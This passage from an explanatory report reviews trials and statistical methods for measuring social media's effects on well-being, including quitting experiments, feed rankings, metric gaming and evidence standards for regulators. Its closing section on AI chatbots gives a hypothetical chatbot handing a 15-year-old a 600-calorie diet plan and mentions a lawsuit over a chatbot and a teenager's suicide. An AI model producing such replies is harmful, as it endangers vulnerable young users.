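An effect of this size could still matter across a large population. Suppose depression scores on the invented video app follow a bell curve, and 20% of users score above the cut-off for further questions. A harmful shift of 0.06 standard deviations would raise that share to about 21.7%. The increase would put about a million more of the app's 60 million users above the cut-off, and it would exceed the one-point limit set by the invented panel.

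The exact numbers warrant caution. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who agree to give up Facebook for $25 a week may differ from those who don't. As in Project Mercury, participants knew whether they had quit, which may have affected the results, though the control group's week away from Facebook reduces that problem.

### What replaced the missing hours

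People who quit Facebook or Instagram spent much of the time this freed up on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsers. Allcott and colleagues tracked the phones of some participants and found that the Facebook group spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, but only nine fewer minutes on all apps combined. The Instagram group spent 20 fewer minutes a day on Instagram, with no measurable fall in total app use.

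The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with the apps that replaced it. If every app were equally bad for people, the trial would find no effect. A small benefit from leaving one platform does not show how much people would benefit from leaving all of them, or whether they would benefit at all.

A person who quits a platform alone may also miss invitations that their friends still receive there. If the whole group left, they would make their plans somewhere else. Ordinary trials cannot measure the effect of a whole group leaving because they remove scattered individuals.

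The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's early expansion, when it opened to American colleges one group at a time in 2004 and 2005. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The comparison assumes that the two sets of colleges would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is plausible but less certain than it would be with random assignment.

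Facebook had no news feed at the time, so any harm to students must have had another cause, although the result is often cited against algorithmic feeds. The researchers suspect that the site encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. A regulator who looked only at ranking formulas would miss this kind of harm.

### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Researchers have run dozens of smaller trials, and reviewers have reached different conclusions about them. Allcott and colleagues averaged seven earlier trials that lasted at least a week, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. Results ranged from 0.02 in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in one with 140. Trials this small can easily produce a large effect or none by chance. The team also listed 26 related experiments that did not meet its criteria, so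 a reviewer with different criteria would average different studies.

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, reaches the conclusion in its title. It also discusses an earlier review in which five of seven trials found a significant fall in depression. But the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks from social media, which might leave people feeling deprived, with longer ones, which more often seemed to help.

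The answer can also depend on the choice of outcome. A break might relieve symptoms of depression without making people more satisfied with their lives, or improve their sleep while leaving them lonelier. Reviewers may hide real effects if they combine all these measures into one average, or miss harms if they choose only one.

Studies without a control group can appear to show much larger effects. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) followed 373 young adults and reported that a one-week break reduced symptoms of anxiety by 16.1% and depression by 24.8%. But it did not randomly assign some participants to carry on as usual, and several psychologists quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) said this limited the study's value. People often sign up for a break when they feel unusually bad,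 and many would have felt better a week later anyway.

### Why changing the feed is a different test

When people leave a platform, they lose messages from friends, local groups and event invitations along with the feed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that the effects of social media also depend on how it displays content and what controls it gives people. A trial in which people quit a platform measures the combined effect of losing all of this, compared with whatever they do instead.

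Suppose that on the video app, messages from friends improve a user's mood by 0.05 standard deviations and the ranking formula lowers it by the same amount. A trial of quitting would find no effect, even though a better formula would improve the user's mood. Conversely, people who quit might feel better because they went to bed earlier, and reordering the clips would not have the same effect if they still watched until one in the morning.

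Regulators usually have to choose among versions of a product that people will keep using, so they need to know whether one feed leaves people better off than another. A trial in which people quit the platform cannot measure that difference.

### The 2020 election feeds

Meta and the outside academics ran several other experiments around the 2020 election. The best known tested a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Others showed people fewer reshared posts or less content from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

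The published findings concern politics rather than depression or anxiety, so they don't establish whether algorithms affect well-being, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that algorithms don't matter. A chronological feed is also a crude alternative, because it removes the engagement formula without replacing it with something better. A user who follows angry accounts will still see angry posts.

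In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a further problem in *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed experiment. After the election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made emergency changes to its standard ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group therefore saw this altered feed for part of the study. The chronological feed might have compared more favourably with the ordinary one.

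Their criticism was mainly about exposure to misinformation, and it does not show that the ordinary feed changed anyone's attitudes. But it matters to any regulator who relies on a platform's experiments, because each result depends on both versions of the feed being compared. If the video app's engineers toned down the standard feed halfway through a test, a safer alternative could seem to offer no benefit. Evaluators would need a dated record of changes to both feeds.

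### Removing hostile posts from X

Researchers can now rearrange a real feed without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and asked them to install a browser extension. Each time a participant opened the feed, a language model scored the political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four.

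For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt at that moment, and a longer survey the day after the experiment ended.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness about 4 points lower. Those who saw more of these posts reported increases of about the same size, which suggests that the effect is real. Most participants also said they had noticed no change, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

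The next day's survey, however, found no significant difference in either emotion. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effect may have faded quickly. The later survey was also less precise, because it asked people once to recall the emotions they associated with social media over a week, whereas the average participant had answered at least a dozen surveys about emotions in the feed. In either case, brief reductions in anger do not amount to better mental health. Stanford University (2025) reported that the team was working on feed changes meant to improve mental health, which would directly test whether changing a feed can do so.

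### Five alternative feeds for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted far longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 adults in the final sample. One ranking moved constructive posts up, and another also moved hostile posts down. Each of the other three added one kind of content, either news from reliable sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

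The researchers measured well-being with a standard set of five questions from the World Health Organization about whether people felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their daily lives interesting. The average effect across the five feeds was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019. The plausible range is about −0.04 to +0.03, so these feeds probably did not improve well-being by as much as quitting Facebook did in the 2020 trial. No single feed had a detectable effect either.

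This is the best evidence so far that a platform can change its ranking substantially without changing how people feel about their lives. But participants had little exposure to the changed ranking. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined, and they could still scroll through the ordinary feeds on their phones. People who quit Facebook in the 2020 trial gave up more than four times as many minutes on their phones alone.

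The feeds also had aims other than improving well-being. Four of the five were meant to reduce hostility between political parties, and the fifth to teach people about the news. On average, they reduced hostility slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. Trust in other people, one of the measures Lubin and Gilbert proposed, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Because the feeds had these aims, regulators can learn little from the null result on well-being about a feed designed to protect sleep.

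People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering useful information, meaningful connections and upsetting content. The feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had too little chance to test the feeds on users first, or that reading more about political opponents is unpleasant. A regulator who had ordered these changes to reduce hostility would have missed the decline without also measuring people's experiences.

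Stray and colleagues also summarise a 2026 experiment by Germain Gauthier and others, who switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching feeds had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and no effect on hostility between parties. Like the 2020 election experiments, this one adds little evidence about mental health.

| Experiment | What changed | Participants and length | Result for well-being |
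|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott's 2018 trial | Quitting Facebook | 1,637 adults, four weeks | About 0.09 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Quitting Facebook | 17,802 adults at the end, five weeks longer than the control group | 0.060 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Quitting Instagram | 13,480 adults at the end, five weeks longer than the control group | 0.041 SD better |
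| Braghieri's college study | Facebook's arrival | US students, 2004 to 2005 | 0.085 SD worse |
| 2020 election feeds | Chronological order | More than 20,000 people on each platform, three months | Published results concern politics |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 adults, seven days of changes | Anger and sadness changed in the feed, but not detectably afterwards |
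| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three sites | 9,386 adults, up to six months | No detectable effect (−0.003 SD) |

### Who is affected most

Quitting Instagram may have helped young women much more than the average user. In the 2020 trial, women aged 18 to 24 who quit improved by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large, and none was distinguishable from zero.

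This fits a worry about young women that long predates the trial, but it still needs to be confirmed. Allcott and colleagues had not specified this comparison in advance, and their test of whether the effect differed among the four groups of younger and older men and women narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The pattern was different for Facebook, where people over 35 benefited more from leaving than younger adults did, though this comparison was also exploratory. If the finding holds, a rule that protected only young people would not cover those who gained most from leaving Facebook.

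The 2020 trials found no significant difference in benefit by initial mood or by how much people used the platform, though reformers often expect the heaviest and unhappiest users to suffer most. Allcott's much smaller 2018 trial had found a larger benefit among people who started out feeling worse. The 2020 comparisons split participants at the midpoint, so someone who used Facebook slightly more than average counted as a heavy user, and a severe effect on the top 1% could go undetected in such a large group.

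### Trials with teenagers

Most of the political concern is about children, but none of the large experiments described above included anyone under 18. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial with young people, notes that few earlier trials had included minors. The adult results may not apply to teenagers, who are at a different stage of development and whose friendships may depend more on the apps.

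*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) is an observational study of 1,195 Australian adolescents who answered yearly surveys from age 12. Among those who used social media for over two hours a day, about six more in every hundred had high levels of depressive symptoms the following year than among those who used it for less than an hour. The risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

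Asking about use first and symptoms a year later makes it less likely that the depression came before the heavy use. But a troubled home could still lead a child both to spend more time online and to become depressed. When Allcott and colleagues applied common non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were sometimes too high, sometimes too low, and occasionally had the wrong sign.

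In May 2026, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tested social media restrictions with 309 families. Its commissioned study, *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), tested three restrictions on 13-to-17-year-olds for a month: a 15-minute daily limit on apps, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and removal of social media apps. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, but many felt cut off from their friends, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. The study relied on interviews and was designed to learn how families coped, so it cannot reliably estimate the effect on health.

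A randomised trial can give a clear answer only if it is big enough. *Innovations in Practice* describes an 82-person pilot in which researchers asked British pupils aged 13 to 18 to give up smartphones and social media for 21 days. If the participants were split evenly into two groups, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.22 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of quitting Facebook among adults.

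A much larger trial is under way in Bradford, in northern England. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), a public registry entry, sets a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half the year groups to one hour of social media a day in total and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The other year groups will install the app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, and the researchers will also measure depression and well-being.

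This design addresses two weaknesses of the adult trials. A pupil who reaches the limit on Instagram cannot move to TikTok, because the limit covers all the listed apps combined. The researchers also assign whole year groups, so classmates will face the limits together and a pupil is less likely to miss their online conversations. Pupils will still know which trial group they are in, and some will have friends in other years.

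The trial is due to finish in May 2027. The limits it tests resemble those Meta accepted in its August settlement, so the results should help show whether such rules work. Amy Orben, one of the trial's leaders, expects evidence from Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s to complement the trial's findings (University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*). Neither the trial nor the ban will show whether a different ranking formula would be better for teenagers who keep using the apps.

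### What each side can fairly claim

Sceptics can fairly point out that the effects shrank as the trials grew. The large Facebook trial found about half the average benefit of the earlier ones. This often happens when small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, though differences in method may also explain it. Sceptics can add that no experiment open to public scrutiny has yet shown that changing a feed improves people's general well-being, so an agency that required a particular ranking formula today on mental health grounds would be guessing that it works.

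The experiments have not shown that feeds are safe. The longest test of ranking covered a few minutes a day of desktop use by adults, and its designers were mostly trying to reduce political hostility. A drug company could not show that a tablet was harmless by giving adults a fraction of the usual dose while they kept taking the standard tablet at home.

Reformers can point out that quitting either platform in 2020 improved people's average mood, even though they spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps. Removing hostile posts from X also reduced anger and sadness within days. These results are enough to reject the idea that platforms merely attract people who were already unhappy.

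The results don't support the claim that feeds caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The benefit of quitting Instagram for five weeks at that age was about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline. The true share could be higher or lower, because five weeks without one app is very different from fifteen years in which everyone adopts it.

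The most informative trial would change the feed on people's phones for a year or more, aim explicitly at well-being, and include teenagers. Outsiders would struggle to run it, since Stray and colleagues had to screen more than 250,000 people and spend over $400,000 on recruitment just to change a few minutes of desktop browsing a day. A platform could run the trial as an extension of its ordinary A/B tests.

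## Can continuous measurement detect harm in time to act on it?

In the largest experiments, quitting Facebook or Instagram changed well-being by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. Most product updates affect people much less than quitting a platform does, so a company that added well-being questions to its A/B tests would usually be looking for even smaller effects. Large platforms have enough users to detect very small average effects, but they would have more trouble detecting harm that falls on a few people or takes years to appear.

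### How many answers a test needs

If evaluators survey two groups of *n* people each and express scores in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/*n*). By the usual 5% convention, evaluators call a difference real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to reach that threshold 80% of the time, because chance lowers the result by more than 0.84 standard errors only one time in five. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives roughly 16/*d*² people per group.

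| True effect | Answers needed in each group | People to contact in each group if one in ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 | 1.6 million |

The invented video app got 60,000 answers from each group, enough to detect an average shift of about 0.016 SD. It got only 6,000 answers per group from teenagers, so the smallest shift it could reliably detect among them is about 0.05 SD.

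Evaluators can use a smaller sample by surveying the same people before and after an update. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the required sample by about half.

No doctor would notice a worsening of 0.02 SD in a patient, but across a large user base it can push many people past the threshold for concern. Suppose an app has 100 million users whose symptoms follow a bell curve, and 10% are already above the threshold. If everyone gets worse by 0.02 SD, about another 0.35% of users, or 350,000 people, cross it. (The height of the curve at that point is 0.175, and 0.175 × 0.02 is 0.0035.) Detecting this shift from the share above the threshold alone would take nearly three times as many answers as detecting it from average scores, so a panel that sets its limit on the share should still ask to see the averages.

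### One user in a hundred

The 350,000 figure assumes that everyone gets slightly worse. Evaluators would see the same average if 4% of users got worse by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, but that problem would need a different remedy.

A small group is hard to study even if the company knows who is in it. One per cent of the video app's users is 600,000 people, and a holdout of one user in every hundred would include 6,000 of them. If a tenth of those reply, the evaluators have 600 answers and can detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or more. To detect 0.05 SD with two equal groups, they would need to hold back updates from more than a tenth of the 600,000. Surveying all the rest would roughly halve that fraction.

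If the company doesn't know who is in the group, it needs far more answers to detect the harm. Suppose an update harms 1% of users by half a standard deviation. The average across all users moves by only 0.005 SD, and detecting that change takes 640,000 answers on each side of the test. An evaluator who knew which users to ask would need only 64 on each side.

*Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* similarly criticizes social media researchers for often combining different digital activities, different outcomes, and data from girls and boys. This can make a clinically relevant association between heavy use and symptoms in girls look negligible. Reporting many groups and outcomes separately would address this, but the extra comparisons would also produce more false alarms.

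### Eighty comparisons a year

An evaluator who tracks five measures in four groups every quarter makes 80 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, about four of them will look significant even if the app has no effect on anyone, and the chance of at least one such false alarm is 98%. (About two of the four will look like benefits, which the company may be happy to publicise.)

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 80, so that each comparison requires stronger evidence. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%, but each comparison needs about 2.3 times as many answers to detect the same effect.

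It is usually better to name one or two main outcomes in advance and treat the rest as leads. If a lead looks bad, evaluators repeat that comparison next quarter with new respondents. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction, so four false alarms a year become about one every ten years. But if the harm is real, users are exposed to it for three more months, and evaluators are more likely to miss it. A harm that each survey has an 80% chance of detecting will show up in both only 64% of the time, unless the second survey is larger.

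Checking results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If evaluators check one survey five times as the answers come in, and stop as soon as a difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Drug trials address this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Platforms could do the same, which would let them stop a clearly dangerous test within days without reacting to every brief dip in the results.

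### Harm that spreads to the holdout

All these calculations ignore the effect that updated users have on people in the holdout, which can be large. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment in which Facebook let American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and another 280,000 through its effect on users' friends. A comparison limited to the people who got the message would have detected less than a fifth of the total.

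Similarly, when researchers switch people to a chronological feed, those people still see posts that their friends found on the algorithmic feed and reshared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such spillover usually biases estimates towards zero, though they accept that it could sometimes do the opposite. They therefore think that the method may have produced many of the null results in social media experiments, and that researchers cannot correct for this afterwards.

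Their remedy is to assign clusters of connected people to the same version, which resembles comparing whole towns. Companies have long done this in their own product tests, but the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election studies assigned people individually.

Assigning users in clusters requires a much larger test, because classmates resemble one another. Suppose the video app assigns whole school year groups with 200 users each, and 2% of the variation in mood lies between year groups. Each answer then carries about a fifth as much information as an independent one (1 + 199 × 0.02 ≈ 5). Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 32,000 answers per side, or 160 year groups if everyone replied. An app with six million teenage users could find that many groups, but a university would struggle to.

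### Apps that people use because others do

Even a well-designed cluster test only compares two versions of an app. If the main harm comes from everyone else being on the app, both versions will cause it and the test will show no difference.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would usually conclude from this that the apps were making them better off.

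The researchers then asked students about leaving the app together with every other participant at their university. In that case, the average user would pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. Non-users favored the idea even more strongly, and 83% of those who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it gone from campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, while wishing it did not exist. Only 5% of participants wished that Maps, the comparison app, did not exist.

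Users who wanted an app gone but still used it most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason (76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok). This is a problem for any regulator that treats continued use as evidence of benefit.

The results are less clear than the averages suggest. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. But 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence, while 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may find it hard to imagine a campus without the apps, and what they would pay does not measure their mental health. They are also all adults, and probably depend more than most people on one close social circle.

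Still, a holdout would miss this harm, and a platform's own survey would not reach non-users. Outside researchers would have to survey non-users, or pay whole campuses to leave the platform and compare them with others. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results particularly strengthen the case for restricting features that make people afraid of being left out. Evaluators could test such a change campus by campus, for example by hiding who is online.

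### Effects slower than the test

Suppose a new feed lowers users' mood by 0.01 SD for each month of use. Evaluators would need 160,000 answers in each group to detect the harm after one month, about 18,000 after three months, and only 1,100 after a year. They would need fewer answers over time only because the harm to users would be growing.

Experiments that take an app away can also mislead, because if years of use have changed a person's mood or habits, a few weeks without the app may not reverse the change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would remain about as fluent as before, and a careless researcher would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, people who stop smoking feel irritable at first, and a two-week trial would miss nearly all the benefit.

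Gauthier's experiment on X supports this worry. Switching people to the algorithmic feed affected their political opinions, but switching others away from it did not. An ordinary holdout avoids part of the problem because it compares people who get a new feature with people who never had it. But almost everyone in the holdout will have used the app for years, and the holdout cannot undo the effects of that use.

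Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that people who have never used these platforms are becoming scarce, but a new group of 13-year-olds opens accounts every year. A platform could randomly give some of them a feed that was not optimized for viewing time, then follow them all for several years. Evaluators could report every six months to allow action before the study ends, but the early reports would detect only large effects.

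### Products that change during the test

In a year-long holdout at the video app, the holdout group would go without more than 300 updates, at the earlier rate of 80 a quarter. By December the evaluators would know the combined effect of those updates. If the company introduced a harmful feature in February and removed it in June, the December survey might show no harm, although millions of people had been exposed to the feature for four months.

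Overlapping holdouts would help. The company could start a new one each quarter and keep each for a year, so that after the first year four are always running. If evaluators survey the January and April holdouts on the same day in June, the two versions will differ only in the changes made from January to March. However, this would keep 4% of users on an older version at any time, instead of 1%.

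Another remedy is to test features that last. A ranking formula may last only a day, but infinite scroll and autoplay have been around for years, so findings about them stay useful for longer. These findings can still go out of date as content and users change, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to keep re-estimating the effects of such changes, as companies presumably already do for clicks and viewing time.

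### People who do not reply

In the invented quarter, nine in ten people ignored the survey. This does not bias the comparison if the same kinds of people ignore it in both groups. But it would if autoplay made some teenagers depressed, and depressed teenagers who had just watched two hours of video were less willing to answer questions.

| Teenagers | Holdout | Updated app |
|---|---|---|
| True share with high depression scores | 25% | 28% |
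| Reply rate among those with high scores | 10% | 8% |
| Reply rate among everyone else | 10% | 10% |
| Share with high scores among those who reply | 25.0% | 23.7% |

A real rise of three percentage points now looks like a fall of more than one point. A larger survey would not fix this, because it would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer.

The overall reply rate would be 10% in the holdout and 9.4% in the updated app. With 60,000 teenagers contacted in each group, that gap is too large to be due to chance, so it would serve as a warning. Evaluators could then choose a few thousand non-repliers at random, and phone them and offer them payment to find out how they differ. They could also check records that need no reply, such as viewing after midnight, although these are only indirect evidence of health.

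### Indicators that mislead

Intermediate indicators can make up for many of these weaknesses because they change sooner and by more than health does. Lubin and colleagues describe a chain of effects that runs from how a person uses an app, through what they experience there, their psychological reaction and their daily habits, to their health. If each step passes on half the effect of the one before, an update that raises viewing by 0.2 SD would worsen health by 0.0125 SD. Evaluators could detect the first effect with 400 people in each group, but would need about 100,000 in each for the second.

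The same arithmetic shows how much trust it takes to rely on an indicator. The change in viewing looks the same whether one of those steps passes on half of the effect, a tenth of it, or none.

Doctors have been badly misled in this way. In the 1980s they gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with those irregularities were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers finally ran a large randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

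In a more recent case, the FDA itself approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 because the drug cleared a protein from patients' brains, although it was unclear whether the drug helped them. Marks (2022) recounts in *Automating FDA Regulation* that the agency acted against the advice of its expert committee and that three of the advisers resigned. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit.

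A platform's midnight curfew might help teenagers sleep longer without improving their mood, or reduce unwanted messages by driving conversations to another app. Lubin and colleagues cite research suggesting that reports of bad experiences do predict later health. But irregular heartbeats also predicted death, and some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. Regulators need to know whether changes that improve the indicator also improve health, which requires measuring both in a series of long experiments. Until someone does that, regulators can use an indicator to decide which features to investigate, but it is weak evidence that a feature is safe.

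### Scores that companies learn to improve

Any measure with consequences gives a company a reason to improve its score in the easiest way available. Marks notes the concern that companies can exploit surrogate end points to rush treatments to market. Volkswagen did worse when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

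A platform could manipulate the results in many ways. It could send the depression questionnaire on Saturday mornings, or show cheerful clips for a week beforehand. It could also add controls that do nothing. In their 2022 survey of recommender systems, Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that such "placebo controls" may increase satisfaction without any actual improvement, so a question about whether users feel in control of their feed would be easy to game.

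Evaluators can make this harder by choosing the survey dates themselves, keeping them secret, and changing some of the questions each time. Outside surveys like those in the abatement plan would also help. If mood measured inside the app improved every quarter while the outside results stayed flat, someone should investigate the difference.

How the company uses the score also matters. A ranking system trained to raise reported mood would find anything in millions of users' reactions that moved the answers, including things nobody intended. The score is much less likely to be distorted if the company uses well-being as a limit, checked after the engineers have finished, but the risk returns whenever a product is close to the limit.

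### Experiments without consent

In January 2012 Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. It showed some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The first group then wrote slightly fewer positive words, and the second wrote slightly fewer negative ones. Facebook published the results in 2014 with academic co-authors, including Jeff Hancock, who is now Haidt's partner in the national survey of teenagers.

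The largest effects were about 0.02 SD, which takes 40,000 people per group to detect. These effects were on the words people wrote, so the study did not establish that anyone felt worse, but it still caused an uproar. Facebook said that users had consented by accepting its data policy when they joined. The journal later published a statement of concern about whether participants had been able to give informed consent or opt out. Lubin and Gilbert cite the episode as an example of the risks of such research.

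Continuous measurement would involve far more people than Facebook's experiment did, and would go on indefinitely. Its defenders can point out that Facebook could have permanently made the same change to everyone's feed without needing an ethics board's approval. It seems perverse to object only when a company keeps a comparison group and publishes what it finds.

That is a good defence of testing changes a company was going to make anyway, but it does not cover an experiment that makes some people's feeds sadder to see what happens. It is also weaker for children, who cannot consent for themselves and whose parents may never have read the policy.

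Asking everyone's permission would solve the ethical problem but bias the results, since people who volunteer differ from those who don't. As a reasonable compromise, companies could tell all users that they run such tests and let them opt out. Outside reviewers would have to approve any test that might make people worse off, and the company would stop a test early if it did. Users can decline to answer the questionnaires.

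### How much evidence is enough to act?

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm. Amy Orben, who helps lead the Bradford trial, and Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, partly blame how governments use science.

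According to the University of Cambridge, researchers describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late or never. Without it, governments hesitate to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. The products also change every day or week, so a study may be out of date before anyone publishes it.

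Realistic tests are scarce. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* cites an analysis of 20 years of research on online trust and safety, in which only 2% of the studies were experiments on live platforms.

Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which scientists would begin testing remedies while still gathering evidence of harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence was enough to start. If a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence, so the company could no longer delay action by refusing to collect data.

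They would also set up public registries where people could report harm, as drivers and doctors already do for cars and medicines. A registry can catch rare harms that a survey would miss. If a feature seriously injures one user in 100,000, a survey that gets 60,000 answers will more likely than not miss every victim. The video app would have 600 victims, and if one in 20 filed a report, investigators would have 30 cases to look into, though they would still have to find out whether the feature was the cause. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which discusses Matias's work, adds that people with urgent problems lose faith in scientists who tell them to wait.

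Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, make the best case for caution in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*. They show how easily official bodies overstate uncertain research, though they do not reply directly to Orben and Matias. They compared reports on social media and adolescents by the US Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies. The three reports cited similar kinds of studies but shared fewer than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. Some citations did not support the claims attached to them. For example, the American Psychological Association cited studies of laptops in classrooms to support a statement about the lack of time limits on social media.

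Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies built on overstated evidence may not work, may do unintended harm, and may make the public lose trust in scientists. A strict age limit, for instance, could cut teenagers off from support they get online. An earlier article that Przybylski co-wrote, *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), argued that researchers should fix the persistent flaws in their studies before a wave of similar work on AI and children.

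The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments must act under uncertainty and mainly ask them to be honest about it. Orben and Matias want a low standard of evidence for testing a remedy, which is much easier to justify than a low standard for imposing one permanently.

How much evidence a government needs should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose leaving autoplay on, if it is harmful, would hurt teenagers ten times as much as removing it needlessly. Then switching it off is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If banning all social media needlessly would do as much damage as failing to ban it when it is harmful, a ban is worthwhile only if social media is more likely than not to be harmful. These ratios are guesses, but a difference like this is why the same evidence could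 justify switching off autoplay and not banning social media.

Many governments have gone straight to limiting children's use of social platforms. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* lists Australia, Brazil, France and Denmark among the countries that have passed or are preparing such limits. Britain announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026. BMJ Group's *The UK's social media ban is a gamble* notes that the evidence for such bans is still weak, and that an early evaluation found Australia's largely ineffective in its first six months.

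A ban that starts everywhere on the same day also leaves no comparison group. Meta's night-time block would have the same problem if it reached every teenager at once. Governments could introduce new rules in randomly chosen areas first, and a year later they would have much better grounds for extending or dropping them.

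## Does the model fit AI chatbots?

Most reformers wrote their plans for social media feeds. A feed selects from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own replies, in private, to one person at a time. This makes experiments on chatbots easier to run and responsibility for the content clearer, but it leaves outsiders much less to examine.

### When the company's software writes every word

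Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl asks a chatbot for help with dieting, and it gives her a plan of 600 calories a day. A video app could say that its users made its dieting clips, but the chatbot's maker can't say that users wrote the plan. This may matter in court, because Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post but probably doesn't cover text that a company's own software writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on that question in this case.

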